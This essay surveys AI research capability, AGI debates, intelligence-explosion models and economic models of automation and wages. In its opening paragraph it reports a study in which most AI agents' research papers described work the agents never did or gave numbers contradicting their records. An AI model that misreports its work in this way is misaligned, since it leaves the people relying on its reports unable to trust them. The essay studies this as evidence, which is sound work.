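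Two papers are a small sample, and newer models have since replaced Opus 4.8, but larger tests had similar results. *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026) reports on nine agents that each wrote 15 follow-up papers in fields such as plasma physics and materials science. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions that scientists at American national laboratories had set for a good paper. An honesty check was failed by 114 of them, most often because they described work the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted its records. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) found that in AI research, agents achieved at most 15 percent of the gains from a recent method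 devised by people.

The likely cause is how developers train models. Training can reward proofs and programs that work because a computer can check millions of them automatically, but it can't check in the same way whether a research question is worth asking. Marcus adds that Alpöge and Claude relied on a library of over two million lines of formal mathematics, and that biology and business have nothing like it. He compares the Riemann proof to Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov, an astonishing result that didn't carry over to much else.

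This explanation predicts slower progress where work is harder to check, but it gives no reason to think progress will be absent there. The Remote Labor Index depends on human judgement, and its best score rose about sixteenfold in 13 months. However, its projects come with a brief, which makes them less open-ended than research. It is therefore unclear whether the chasm is growing or whether open-ended work is improving as mathematics did, only later.

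Kapoor and colleagues don't claim that it is permanent. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. Their example is medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. Narayanan and Kapoor had made a similar argument in 2025 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, which compares AI to electricity and the internet.

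### Whether human-level intelligence has already arrived

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue that current language models are already AGI. They define AGI as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a person can do. They do not require it to think as humans do, or to have perfection or mastery of every field, since no individual has either.

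Chen and colleagues infer intelligence from behaviour, as we do with other people, and look for increasingly demanding evidence. Johnson, writing for the University of California, where all four of them work, describes three levels of evidence. The first is ordinary conversation. The second is expert performance, such as winning gold medals in olympiads and solving PhD-level problems in several fields. The third is revolutionary discovery, which hardly anyone achieves. In February 2026, Chen and colleagues said that models had reached the first two levels. The Riemann proof, nine months later, is at least a candidate for the third.

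They also answer several familiar objections. One is that models rarely set their own goals, but an oracle that answered every question correctly would be intelligent even if it spoke only when asked. Another is that models have no bodies, but the physicist Stephen Hawking was no less intelligent when he could communicate only through text and synthesised speech.

In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a discussion on the philosophy site Daily Nous, readers found weak points in Chen and colleagues' argument. Daniel Story noted that they define AGI by what people can do, then dismiss tasks that involve movement as a human-centred bias. Will Conner objected that Hawking did have a body and goals of his own. *Turing cycles* (2026) criticises the comment for switching from "general intelligence" to "AGI" as if they were the same. These are fair criticisms. By the stricter definition,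 which requires the full range of human cognitive tasks, systems that fail most freelance projects and write poor research papers are not yet AGI, however good they are at mathematics.

*Nature* also published a reply, *AI and the human mind*, in which Vannacci (2026) objects to comparing people and language models by their outputs, as if both were black boxes. Our concept of intelligence comes from human minds, whose workings we don't fully understand. But we know how language models work, because engineers built them to predict text, and Vannacci thinks this explains their behaviour without any appeal to intelligence. On this view, establishing AGI would require behaviour that the known mechanism can't fully explain.

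Vannacci's standard is too strict. Every machine works by some mechanism, so a machine we fully understood could never meet the standard, whatever it did. If neuroscientists one day fully explained the brain, we would not conclude that people had never been intelligent. We can also know that training rewards correct predictions without knowing how a model reaches an answer. Anthropic's researchers, for example, had to trace how Claude adds two numbers. In any case, the reply is about what deserves the word "intelligence" and contains no prediction of a task that models will fail.

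### What a run of broken limits can prove

Chen and colleagues dismiss "hypotheses that retreat before each new success" as dogma. A critic who says that machines can't play chess, then can't translate, then can't do original mathematics, has a poor record, and we should trust the next claim less. Suppose we initially think it equally likely that half the limits such critics name are permanent and that none are. If they name six limits independently and machines overcome all six, the odds become 64 to 1 in favour of none being permanent. This calculation is fair only if we count every limit the critics named, including those machines haven't overcome, and people tend to remember the ones machines have overcome.

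Even then, critics have lost credibility only as judges of which limits are permanent. No list of successes can refute the claim that there is some task people can do and no machine ever will, because that task might not be on the list. The tasks machines mastered first may also have been the easiest for them. Optimists have a poor record too. In 1965 Simon predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

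When machines do something they were said to be unable to do, how much this counts against a critic depends on why the critic thought machines were limited. The success of image recognition and translation counts against Dreyfus's theory that such work needs a human body, because the theory predicted failure. It is hardly evidence against Penrose, who would expect a computer to manage both. A Lean proof doesn't refute Penrose either, since it consists of the rule-following he accepts computers can do, but it does show how much mathematics they can do by following rules.

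Machines have some permanent limits, such as being unable to solve the halting problem, but as far as anyone knows people share that one. To justify expecting a lasting gap in ability, a critic would have to name a task that people do, such as choosing a good research question, and explain why no machine could learn it.

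## What software with human abilities could do, and whether it would improve itself

If developers eventually build AGI, it will probably surpass people soon afterwards, because a program has several advantages over an equally able person.

### From matching people to surpassing them

*Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) lists many advantages that software could have over human minds. One is speed. A model that writes 100 tokens a second produces as much text as a novel in about 20 minutes, and faster chips would shorten that. Another is copying. Training a surgeon takes ten years or more, but a company with one program that can do a job can run a thousand copies as soon as it has the chips. The company can also send what one copy has learned to all the others as a file. Developers can also edit a program, test the change on a copy, and undo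 it if it does harm, which nobody can do with a brain.

Sotala also lists human handicaps that a program need not share, such as reasoning that serves our social interests better than it serves the truth. Models that learn from human text may pick up some of these anyway.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom distinguished between thinking faster than people, thinking with far more minds at once, and thinking better. Software that matched one good researcher could quickly outdo people in speed and numbers, even if it never thought any better.

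Speed and numbers help with some kinds of work more than others, since even a fast mind has to wait for a crop to grow. Copies of one program also share its blind spots, so if one misreads a result, the others probably will too. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that even a huge number of mediocre researchers may be no substitute for one genius.

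### How many workers the chips could run

Chan and colleagues estimate how many AI researchers a single company could run on the chips it already has:

1. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10<sup>13</sup> tokens a day.
2. On a set of AI research tasks, models wrote an average of 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which is one working day for a person.
3. Dividing 10<sup>13</sup> by 500,000 gives 20 million researchers.

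They allow for an error of about ten times in either direction, so the range is 2 million to 200 million. The leading AI companies each employ thousands of human researchers at most.

The estimate assumes that a system as good as an expert would cost no more to run than today's systems, and that OpenAI would stop serving its customers and use every chip for research. The figure of 500,000 tokens comes from older models that could not do all of an expert's work, and better work may need much more reasoning. But even if the work took 100 times as many tokens, the same chips could run 200,000 researchers.

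The brain's computing power gives a rough check. An H100, a widely used AI chip, does about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, which Carlsmith thought would probably be enough to match a brain. At that rate, a million such chips would run about a million human-level minds, or from 10,000 to 100 million across his main range of estimates. Both methods are very imprecise, but they suggest that a company with software as good as a human researcher would soon have far more researchers than it could hire.

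### Good's argument

I. J. Good's 1965 paper went beyond speed and numbers. He argued that machines would also keep getting more intelligent. In outline, following the passage that Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, quotes, the argument is:

1. An ultraintelligent machine can far surpass any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
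3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good's definition implies that the machine would be a better designer than people, but not that an explosion would follow. An explosion requires each machine to design a successor better than itself, and the gains must not shrink too quickly. If the first machine designs one that is 10 percent better, that one designs another that is 5 percent better still, and the gains keep halving, no machine will ever be more than about 21 percent better than the first.

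Chalmers gave a more careful version in 2010. He used "AI" for a machine of human-level intelligence, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for one as far above the most intelligent person as that person is above a mouse. His premises are that there will be AI, that if there is AI there will be AI+, and that if there is AI+ there will be AI++. Each premise holds only if there are no "defeaters", such as a war or a decision not to build the machines.

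In arguing that AI would lead to AI+, Chalmers assumed that people will create AI by an extendible method, meaning one they can improve to produce more intelligent machines. Having children is not extendible, since parents can't get cleverer children by having more of them. Copying a brain might not be either, because a perfect copy would only be as intelligent as the original. Training a neural network looks more promising, since developers have repeatedly produced better models by using more data, more computing power and better algorithms.

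To get from AI+ to AI++, he assumed that a more intelligent designer can produce a correspondingly more intelligent machine, again and again. He accepted that diminishing returns could stop this process. Research usually gets harder as it goes on. Chan and colleagues note that fields such as computer hardware, agriculture and drug development have needed more and more researchers to keep up the same rate of progress. An explosion therefore depends on AI systems doing research multiplying and improving faster than their work gets harder.

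### Whether there is a scale on which to surpass people

Some philosophers think the argument fails at an earlier step, because it treats intelligence as something a machine can have more or less of. In *There Is No Scale of Intelligence*, an interview with Arnold (2026), the philosopher Tim Crane compares calling someone intelligent to calling them moral or rational. It is a judgement of how well they do something, and it depends on the context. A person who is poor at mathematics may be very good at understanding other people. Crane concludes that no single scale could rank people, machines and animals, and that there is therefore no such thing as superintelligence.

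In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, Vallor (2024) objects to the word "superhuman". At a 2023 conference, she asked Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, how a machine without self-reflection, empathy or moral intelligence could become superhuman merely by solving problems faster.

Crane is probably right that no single number measures intelligence. But if one athlete beats another in all ten events, we can tell who is better without deciding how many seconds in a race are worth a metre in the long jump. Likewise, a machine is superintelligent if it is far better than the best people at nearly every cognitive task, taken one at a time. A machine that solved mathematical problems quickly but handled people badly would not qualify, as Vallor would presumably agree.

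The argument for an explosion requires even less than this. Chalmers suggested replacing intelligence with any capacity that helps a system create systems with more of the same capacity. Ability at AI research is the obvious candidate. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) takes this approach, using a measure of research capability that is explicitly not a general measure of intelligence. Many economists avoid the problem by modelling how efficiently software runs. Ord says they are therefore studying a "labour explosion", in which AI workers become more numerous but not necessarily more intelligent.

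However, a system that became vastly better at AI research might not become vastly better at everything else. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) distinguish narrow capabilities from broad ones. AI might improve very quickly at tasks like those in AI research benchmarks but slowly at most other economically valuable work. Crane's doubts don't refute the idea of machines that improve themselves, but they are a good reason to ask which abilities the machines would improve.

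### The returns to research

The simplest model of the feedback loop assumes that AI does all AI research and the number of chips stays fixed. Software efficiency is how much work a given chip can do, so when it doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers.

The key quantity is r, the returns to research. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort, meaning all the research anyone has done so far, doubles. If r is 1, each doubling of efficiency requires total effort to double. If r is ½, it requires total effort to quadruple. In general, each doubling of efficiency takes 2<sup>1/r</sup> times as much new research as the one before. But there are now twice as many researchers to do it, so the time it takes is multiplied by

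2<sup>1/r</sup> / 2 = 2<sup>1/r − 1</sup>.

Each doubling takes less time than the last if r is above 1, and more time if r is below 1, in which case progress gradually fades.

The table shows what this implies if the first doubling takes 4.5 months, about the recent pace. Ten doublings multiply efficiency by about 1,000.

| r | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
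|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 times as long | 5.4 years | 20 years |
| 1 | The same | 4.5 months | 3.75 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | 7 weeks | 2.4 years |
| 1.9 | 0.72 times as long | 1 week | 1.3 years |

Small differences in r therefore matter a lot, but the estimates are imprecise. For Epoch AI, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill used historical data to estimate r in three areas of AI research. Chan and colleagues report that Ho and Whitfill's central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90 percent ranges are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7, and 1.1 to 3.2, so r could easily be below 1 in two of the three areas. In 2025, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, used a range of 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2.

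Chan and colleagues calculate from Ho and Whitfill's central estimates that the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about 17 months after full automation, so a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. This is faster than the simple formula gives because the estimates imply that doubling the number of researchers multiplies the pace by about 2.6. That seems optimistic, since researchers working at the same time often duplicate one another's efforts, and economists usually assume that doubling the number of researchers less than doubles what they achieve. If doubling the number of researchers only doubled the pace and r stayed the same, the tenfold increase would take about 23 months.

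The historical data may also be misleading in other ways. Researchers' computing power grew over the same period, and some of the progress credited to them may be due to that growth. If so, r would be lower with a fixed number of chips. Ho and Whitfill estimated the number of researchers by counting authors on published papers, which could bias the result either way. The estimates also measure how efficiently developers can train a model, while the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how efficiently the finished model runs. But most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after the main training, and including them would raise r.

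Whatever r is now, it must eventually fall below 1, because there are physical limits to how much a chip can do. An intelligence explosion would therefore end, but we can't tell from the model how far it would go first.

### The time each round takes

When r is above 1, the model has the odd consequence that efficiency becomes infinite in a finite time. At r = 1.2, an endless series of doublings would take only about nine times as long as the first, or less than three and a half years. The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff described a similar case in 1985. If AI took two years to double the speed of computers, the faster AI would take one year to double it again, then six months, and so on. After four years, computers would be infinitely fast.

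Nobody expects this to happen. Ord shows that it would require the time for one round of improvement to shrink towards zero. If every round takes some minimum time, only a finite number of rounds fit into four years, and each adds a finite amount. Progress could still be faster than exponential, with each round bringing a larger proportional gain than the last.

Training a leading model can now take three months or more, whereas at r = 1.9 the tenth doubling in the table takes a week. This doesn't rule out rapid doubling, because a new model could bring several doublings at once, and developers can improve an existing model without training a new one from scratch. But the simple model assumes that every improvement immediately helps to find the next one, so real delays would make progress slower than the table suggests, particularly in the later rounds.

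### How fast algorithms are improving

People and AI already improve software together, and their current pace is the baseline for judging what AI could add. In December 2025, Anson Ho and colleagues compared models on a common scale built from many benchmarks. They estimated that better software cuts the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability about sixfold a year. The 4.5-month doubling time comes from this estimate.

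Other measures give different rates. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the training time needed to predict text as well as GPT-2, a small model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or only about 2.5 per year. One likely reason for the difference is that some inventions, such as the transformer (the network design behind today's language models), help large models much more than small ones. Another likely reason is that predicting text is only part of what users want from a model.

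Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better algorithms have been the main source of recent growth in what models can do. He adds that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, including some that were more capable than every earlier model. This is good evidence that companies can make large gains without ever-larger training runs.

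There are signs that AI progress sped up in 2026. OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 of its models, which measures how badly each predicts a sample of computer code it has not seen. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that this measure fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen about seven times as fast, by about 0.156 a year. AI's help with research could explain the change, but so could larger training runs or better data. The measure also covers only the first stage of training. Kaplan notes that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write useful code.

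### Whether research would run out of computing power

Researchers need chips to test their ideas as well as to run AI. If a useful experiment requires a large training run, millions of extra AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting for training runs. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. This is consistent with his view that algorithms matter most, since it may take a great many experiments to find an algorithm that needs little computing power to use.

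How serious this limit is depends on the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute, which is how easily more of one can make up for less of the other. In 2025 Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated it from data on four AI companies. The elasticity was about 2.6 when they compared researchers with research compute, high enough for extra researchers to make up for scarce chips. It was about zero when they assumed that experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, which would mean that extra researchers achieve almost nothing without extra compute.

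More efficient algorithms would not remove the limit in the second case. They would let a company run larger experiments on the same chips, but its largest training runs would grow by the same proportion, so the number of useful experiments would stay the same.

Chan and colleagues consider the question open. Researchers already use tests on small models to predict how much larger ones will perform, and AI might learn to do this better. But some ideas that work in small models fail in large ones, and nobody knows how often that will happen. An AI company could provide better evidence by restricting some of its researchers to small experiments and seeing how much less they discover.

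Data may also run short. Chan and colleagues report an estimate that the supply of text on the internet will grow too slowly to sustain even the current rate of progress after 2028. Models depend less on such text when they learn from their own attempts at problems and a program checks the results, as in mathematics and programming. The same method suits much AI research, where an agent can change a program and measure the result within hours. In biology, feedback often comes from slow, expensive experiments, so rapid improvement in AI research might not bring equally rapid improvement in biology.

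### How well AI chooses experiments

AI researchers could get around a shortage of chips by choosing better experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well models do this. The model being tested proposes experiments and interprets the results, while Claude Opus 4.8 writes and runs the code for every model tested, so a model with poor ideas can't score well just by programming well. The eight tasks cover subjects such as choosing training data and making models resist harmful prompts. Each attempt can use one H100 chip for up to 40 hours.

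Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. At least two experts attempted each task under the same conditions, without AI advice, and the best attempt became the standard for comparison. If the best expert needs 40 hours of chip time to reach a result and a model needs 20, the model has a compute multiplier of 2. Its better choice of experiments saves as much time as chips twice as fast would.

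The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Its attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts. GPT-4, from 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03. The leading models' multiplier doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and about every three months after that.

This is strong evidence that AI can now design experiments as well as good human researchers, at least on tasks like these. But the quality of the final results has improved much more steadily, doubling about every 14.6 months throughout the period. Recent models have mainly become faster at reaching good results, while the results themselves have improved less.

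Jaffe and Sherburn also checked 540 of the models' solutions for new ideas and found no component that was absent from the published literature. The same was true of the human experts' solutions, so the finding doesn't show that people are more original. But we can't use TasteVal to judge whether AI will find the deeper ideas that continued progress may need.

The best experts measured how much a result varied by chance and then ignored any improvement smaller than that, but Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check. Models also did worse when they couldn't see how their work would be scored, which is closer to ordinary research. On four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 when scoring was hidden, though that is too few tasks to be sure the drop was real. Experiments at the leading companies use far more than one chip, so the result may not carry over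 to them.

### If one research skill stays human

TasteVal gives every participant a problem to solve, but choosing a problem worth solving seems to be harder for AI, as Hall and Myers found in political science. In Anthropic's TASTE benchmark, models judge proposals for AI safety research. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60 percent of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another an estimated 77 percent of the time.

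In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had six models write more than 90,000 research proposals based on work published up to 2025, and compared them with what researchers in the same fields published in 2026. The models chose similar broad directions, but their concrete approaches fell far behind. Both tests score models on agreement with people, so a model would get no credit for a brilliant idea that nobody else had. The results are still some evidence of a weakness, because a model with good judgement should often recognise what experts recognise.

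Suppose that choosing problems takes a tenth of researchers' time, and that AI never learns to do it but can do unlimited amounts of all the other work. Researchers can then spend all their time choosing problems, ten times as much as before. If every project still needs the same proportion of this work, research can go at most ten times as fast.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a general formula for this ceiling on research capacity:

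L(1 − α)<sup>−1/(1 − σ)</sup>.

L is the amount of human research labour, α is the share of tasks that AI can do, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. There is a ceiling only if σ is below 1. In the example, α is 0.9 and σ is 0, so the ceiling is 10 times L. If σ is 0.5, doing more of the other tasks partly makes up for choosing problems less carefully, and the ceiling rises to 100 times L.

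More efficient software would bring research closer to the ceiling without raising it. The ceiling rises only if AI takes over some of the remaining human tasks. But that wouldn't be enough by itself, since it would spread the same computing power over more tasks. Research needs both kinds of progress to keep accelerating. A tenfold ceiling would still allow ten years of research in one year, which would be a huge change even if the acceleration then stopped.

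People still do much of the work at AI companies, but their share is falling quickly. At Anthropic, AI completed 1 percent of research and development with only high-level human supervision in March 2026 and 26 percent in August, according to company figures that Chan and colleagues cite.

Cunningham and colleagues tried to calculate whether AI already helps AI research enough for progress to accelerate by itself. They measured ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They estimate that progress would accelerate by itself only if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They put the actual gain at about 9 percent per point, based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, but they think this gain has been rising.

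Their calculation leaves out AI's growing skill at choosing experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn added it, using TasteVal's finding that the compute multiplier now doubles with every 4.6 points on the index. If AI did all the research, progress would then sustain itself under most of the assumptions Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible. If a third of research spending still went to human researchers, progress would sustain itself only under the more favourable half of those assumptions. If experiments also took more than about 30 percent of spending, it would not sustain itself under any of them.

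They also put their result into a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group that publishes scenarios for advanced AI. The share of simulations in which better research judgement alone makes progress accelerate rose from 51 to 88 percent. This assumes that the recent trend continues, and that AI's choice of problems improves as fast as its choice of experiments, which TasteVal did not measure.

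## Economic models of work that software can copy

If people still have to choose the problems, there is a limit to how much AI can speed up research. The same reasoning applies to a whole economy, so economists who study AI divide work into tasks and ask what share only people can do. In their models, a permanent gap in ability would appear as a set of tasks that machines never take over. A gap in method or experience would appear only if it changed what machines could do or what customers would pay for.

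### The ceiling set by human-only tasks

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones treat AI as the latest stage of an automation process at least 200 years old. In their model, people do some tasks, machines do the others, and the economy needs all of them. They assume the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below 1, so the human tasks can limit output.

At an elasticity of 0.5 the arithmetic is easy. Let h be the weight of the tasks that only people can do, H the amount people produce in each of those tasks, and M the amount machines produce in each of the others. Total output is then

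Y = 1 / (h/H + (1 − h)/M).

The average speed of a journey follows the same formula. Someone who walks half the distance and flies the other half can't average more than twice walking pace, however fast the plane is. If H stays at 1 while M grows from 1 without limit, the term (1 − h)/M shrinks towards zero and output rises from 1 towards 1/h. Output can grow at most twofold if human-only tasks have half the weight, tenfold if they have 10 percent, and 100-fold if they have 1 percent.

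Much of the gain comes early. With h at 10 percent, a tenfold increase in what machines produce raises total output about 5.3-fold, and a 100-fold increase raises it about 9.2-fold. At that point, human-only tasks account for 92 percent of spending, up from 10 percent, because everything else has become much cheaper. This is a version of Baumol's cost disease, in which the work that is hardest to speed up takes a growing share of income.

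These ceilings assume that people who lose their tasks to machines don't take up other work. But they could move into the tasks that machines can't do, like the researchers who could spend all their time choosing problems. If people start out spread evenly over all the tasks, this move raises H from 1 to 1/h, and the ceiling becomes 1/h².

The table also gives the ceilings at an elasticity of 0.3, the main value in Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026).

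| Weight of human-only tasks | Elasticity 0.5, workers don't move | Elasticity 0.5, workers move | Elasticity 0.3, workers don't move | Elasticity 0.3, workers move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2-fold | 4-fold | 1.3-fold | 2.7-fold |
| 10% | 10-fold | 100-fold | 2.7-fold | 27-fold |
| 1% | 100-fold | 10,000-fold | 7.2-fold | 720-fold |

Real economies fall between the two assumptions about workers. An accountant can't quickly become an electrician, but over a generation many people can change occupations.

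The ceiling also rises whenever machines take over another task. Aghion and colleagues show that if machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year, the economy can grow at a steady rate while workers continue to receive about two-thirds of income. Long-run automation is therefore compatible with the fairly stable growth and wage shares of the twentieth century. This result does not apply if the human tasks run out.

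### Whether human tasks run out

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, examine what happens to wages in each case. They break work down into small steps, such as recalling a theory or reading a student's expression, and rank these by how much computation a machine needs for them. Adding numbers in a spreadsheet needs very little, while walking on two legs over rough ground needs a lot. Over time, machines can perform increasingly complex steps.

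If the complexity of human tasks has an upper bound, machines eventually reach it and can do every task. Korinek and Suh motivate this case by noting that the brain has finite computing capacity. If there is no upper bound, some tasks are always still too complex for machines, though machines eventually master each one.

Automation pushes wages up by making the economy more productive, which raises the value of the work people still do, but it also pushes them down by crowding workers into fewer tasks. With a fixed stock of machines, wages rise at first and later fall as automation spreads. Investment in more machines makes workers scarce again, so the result depends on how fast investment grows relative to automation.

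Korinek and Suh simulated four scenarios with an elasticity of 0.5:

- In "business as usual", machines take over 1 percent of the remaining human tasks each year, and there is no upper bound. Output grows by about 2 percent a year, and wages keep rising.
- In the baseline AGI scenario, machines can do everything after 20 years. Output growth eventually reaches 18 percent a year, but wages collapse before automation is complete.
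- In the aggressive AGI scenario, machines can do everything after five years, and wages collapse after about three.
- In the last scenario, a burst of automation leaves a long tail of harder tasks. Wages collapse, but start growing again from about the ninth year, once investment has caught up.

With the model's starting values, wages collapse to about 36 percent of their initial level and stay there while output keeps growing. Once machines can do every task, an additional worker adds no more to output than an additional unit of machinery.

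An endless supply of human tasks doesn't guarantee rising wages either. With the same values, wages grow fastest when machines take over 9 percent of the remaining tasks each year. At faster rates, investment can't keep up and wage growth slows. Above 18 percent a year, wages eventually collapse even though people always have something to do that machines can't.

People might also choose to keep some jobs human, such as those of priests and judges. If there were enough of these "nostalgic jobs", wages could keep rising even after machines could do everything. Some customers would pay for a person to do the work, so a machine's lack of human experience could matter economically even if it didn't limit the machine's ability.

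### Pay when software can do every job

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that machines can do all economically valuable work given enough compute, and that compute keeps growing. In his model, continued growth requires ever more "bottleneck" work, such as producing energy or advancing science, but not more "supplementary" work, which might include crafts and live performance. Machines eventually take part in all bottleneck work, because a fixed number of people could never supply enough of it. Some supplementary work may stay human because the compute needed to automate it would be more useful elsewhere.

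In the simplest case, where all work is bottleneck work, output becomes

Y = A(Q + C).

Q is the economy's compute, C is the compute it would take to replace all the workers, and A is the output from each unit of compute. The output of people and computers now adds together, so a shortage of people no longer holds back growth. Each worker earns the value of the compute needed to replace them. If the chips that could do a translator's job would bring in $20 an hour elsewhere, the translator earns $20 an hour. Anyone doing work still done only by people earns less than it would cost to replace them, since otherwise a company would automate the job.

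Workers' share of income can't exceed C/(Q + C), where Q is the world's computing capacity and C is the capacity needed to do all human work. This limit falls towards zero as Q grows. Carlsmith's middle estimate for a human brain is 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, so a rough figure for 8 billion people is 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations a second. That is about 8,000 times the world's computing capacity, which Restrepo puts at 10<sup>21</sup>. Capacity would have to double about 13 times to match the human total, and ten more doublings would leave workers with at most 0.1 percent of income.

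Workers can still earn good wages from a tiny share of total income if that income is enormous. Restrepo argues that workers as a group would earn at least as much as in an economy without any compute, because they could always produce things in the old way. If some of them would earn more by doing so, an efficient economy would already have them doing it. But this argument covers only workers' total pay, and pay in a particular occupation can fall suddenly when software becomes able to do its last remaining task.

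The wage collapse that Korinek and Suh describe doesn't contradict this result, because the two comparisons have different starting points. In their model, wages collapse to what people would earn with no machines at all. Workers today earn far more than that because they already work with machines, so a fall to that level would be a large pay cut.

The guarantee also fails if the workers who go off on their own need land or other scarce resources, because they would have to outbid the automated economy for those resources. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* raises a similar problem with physical capital. The world's supply of compute doubles every few years, whereas doubling the American railway network would be an enormous undertaking. If digital workers multiply much faster than railways and factories, each extra worker adds less output, and human pay falls. Pay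 could fall below the cost of living even in an economy that was richer than ever, so how people fared would depend greatly on who owned the computers.

Restrepo also models machines doing science. Growth is then faster but doesn't explode, because he takes the growth of compute as given. This conclusion would no longer hold if self-improving software also made the number of chips grow faster and faster.

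### Hanson's economy of emulated workers

In *The Age of Em*, which Reason reviews in *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, the economist Robin Hanson works out what might happen if the new workers were brain emulations. Researchers can't yet emulate even a fly's brain. Hanson imagines that companies scan about 1,000 people and make billions or even trillions of copies of each. Because an employer can always order another copy, competition drives an emulation's pay down to the cost of its energy and hardware.

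This is close to Restrepo's rule that pay equals the value of the compute needed to do the work. But a human worker in Restrepo's model keeps that money, while an emulation has to spend it to stay running.

Hanson expects such an economy to double in size every month or faster, compared with about every 15 years now. Monthly doubling would make it about 17 million times larger in two years. He bases the figure partly on history, arguing in Angle Journal's *Brain Emulation Economies* (2015) that growth sped up more than a hundredfold when farming replaced foraging and again when industry replaced farming, and that another such jump may come within a century. Econlib (2008) quotes an earlier version, in which a 60- to 250-fold jump would cut the doubling time to between a week and a month. Dividing 15 years by those factors instead gives between three weeks and three months.

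Two past jumps are very little evidence for the size of a third. Hanson's better argument is that emulations can be copied, so their number could grow as fast as factories made hardware. But for the whole economy to double in a month, the factories, mines and power stations would also have to double in a month.

### Epoch AI's GATE model

Epoch AI's GATE model combines the growth of compute with the automation of tasks. In the technical paper, *GATE* (2025), the economy uses part of its compute to train larger AI systems, which can do more tasks, and the rest to run "digital workers". The number of digital workers on a task is the compute assigned to it divided by the compute needed to match one person. These workers add to output, and the economy invests some of that output in more chips and better software.

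Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that annual growth in the GATE model can exceed 20 percent once AI can do only 30 percent of tasks. Growth above 30 percent requires 50 to 70 percent of tasks. These results are compatible with the low ceilings in the table because GATE has ceilings too. At its default elasticity of about 0.6, if automation stopped at 30 percent of tasks, the combined work of people and machines could never exceed about 2.5 times its starting level, even if every displaced worker moved to the remaining tasks. Growth of 20 percent a year would reach that limit in about five years. Growth lasts longer in GATE because AI keeps taking over new tasks.

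With its default settings, the model also predicts 23 percent growth for 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. They therefore added assumptions that slow growth, such as that developers fail to capture all the benefits of their research, investors doubt that AI will get beyond 30 percent of tasks, and displaced workers never find other work. Growth still reached 12 percent a year when AI could do 40 percent of tasks, about as fast as the fastest-growing East Asian economies of the twentieth century.

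*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's announcement of its economic model of the same name, explains that the model assumes AI will eventually be able to do every task, so the model can't be evidence against a permanent gap in ability. The model also treats software as a perfect substitute for workers without counting the robots that physical jobs would need, but it leaves out improvements in other technologies, which would make growth faster.

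The model's investment figures are even further from reality. In the model, the optimal global investment in AI for 2025 was $25 trillion, almost a quarter of world output. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* puts American investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking at 1.4 percent of the country's output in early 2026, up from 0.7 percent. Potlogea and Ho take the gap as some evidence that the world is investing too little, though they can't say what mainly causes the gap. It is at least as good a reason to doubt the model's timing.

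### Weak links

Charles Jones, one of the economists behind the task model, expects much slower change. He compares an economy to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives the example that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Jones still thinks AI "will likely be the most transformative technology of the modern era", as quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026).

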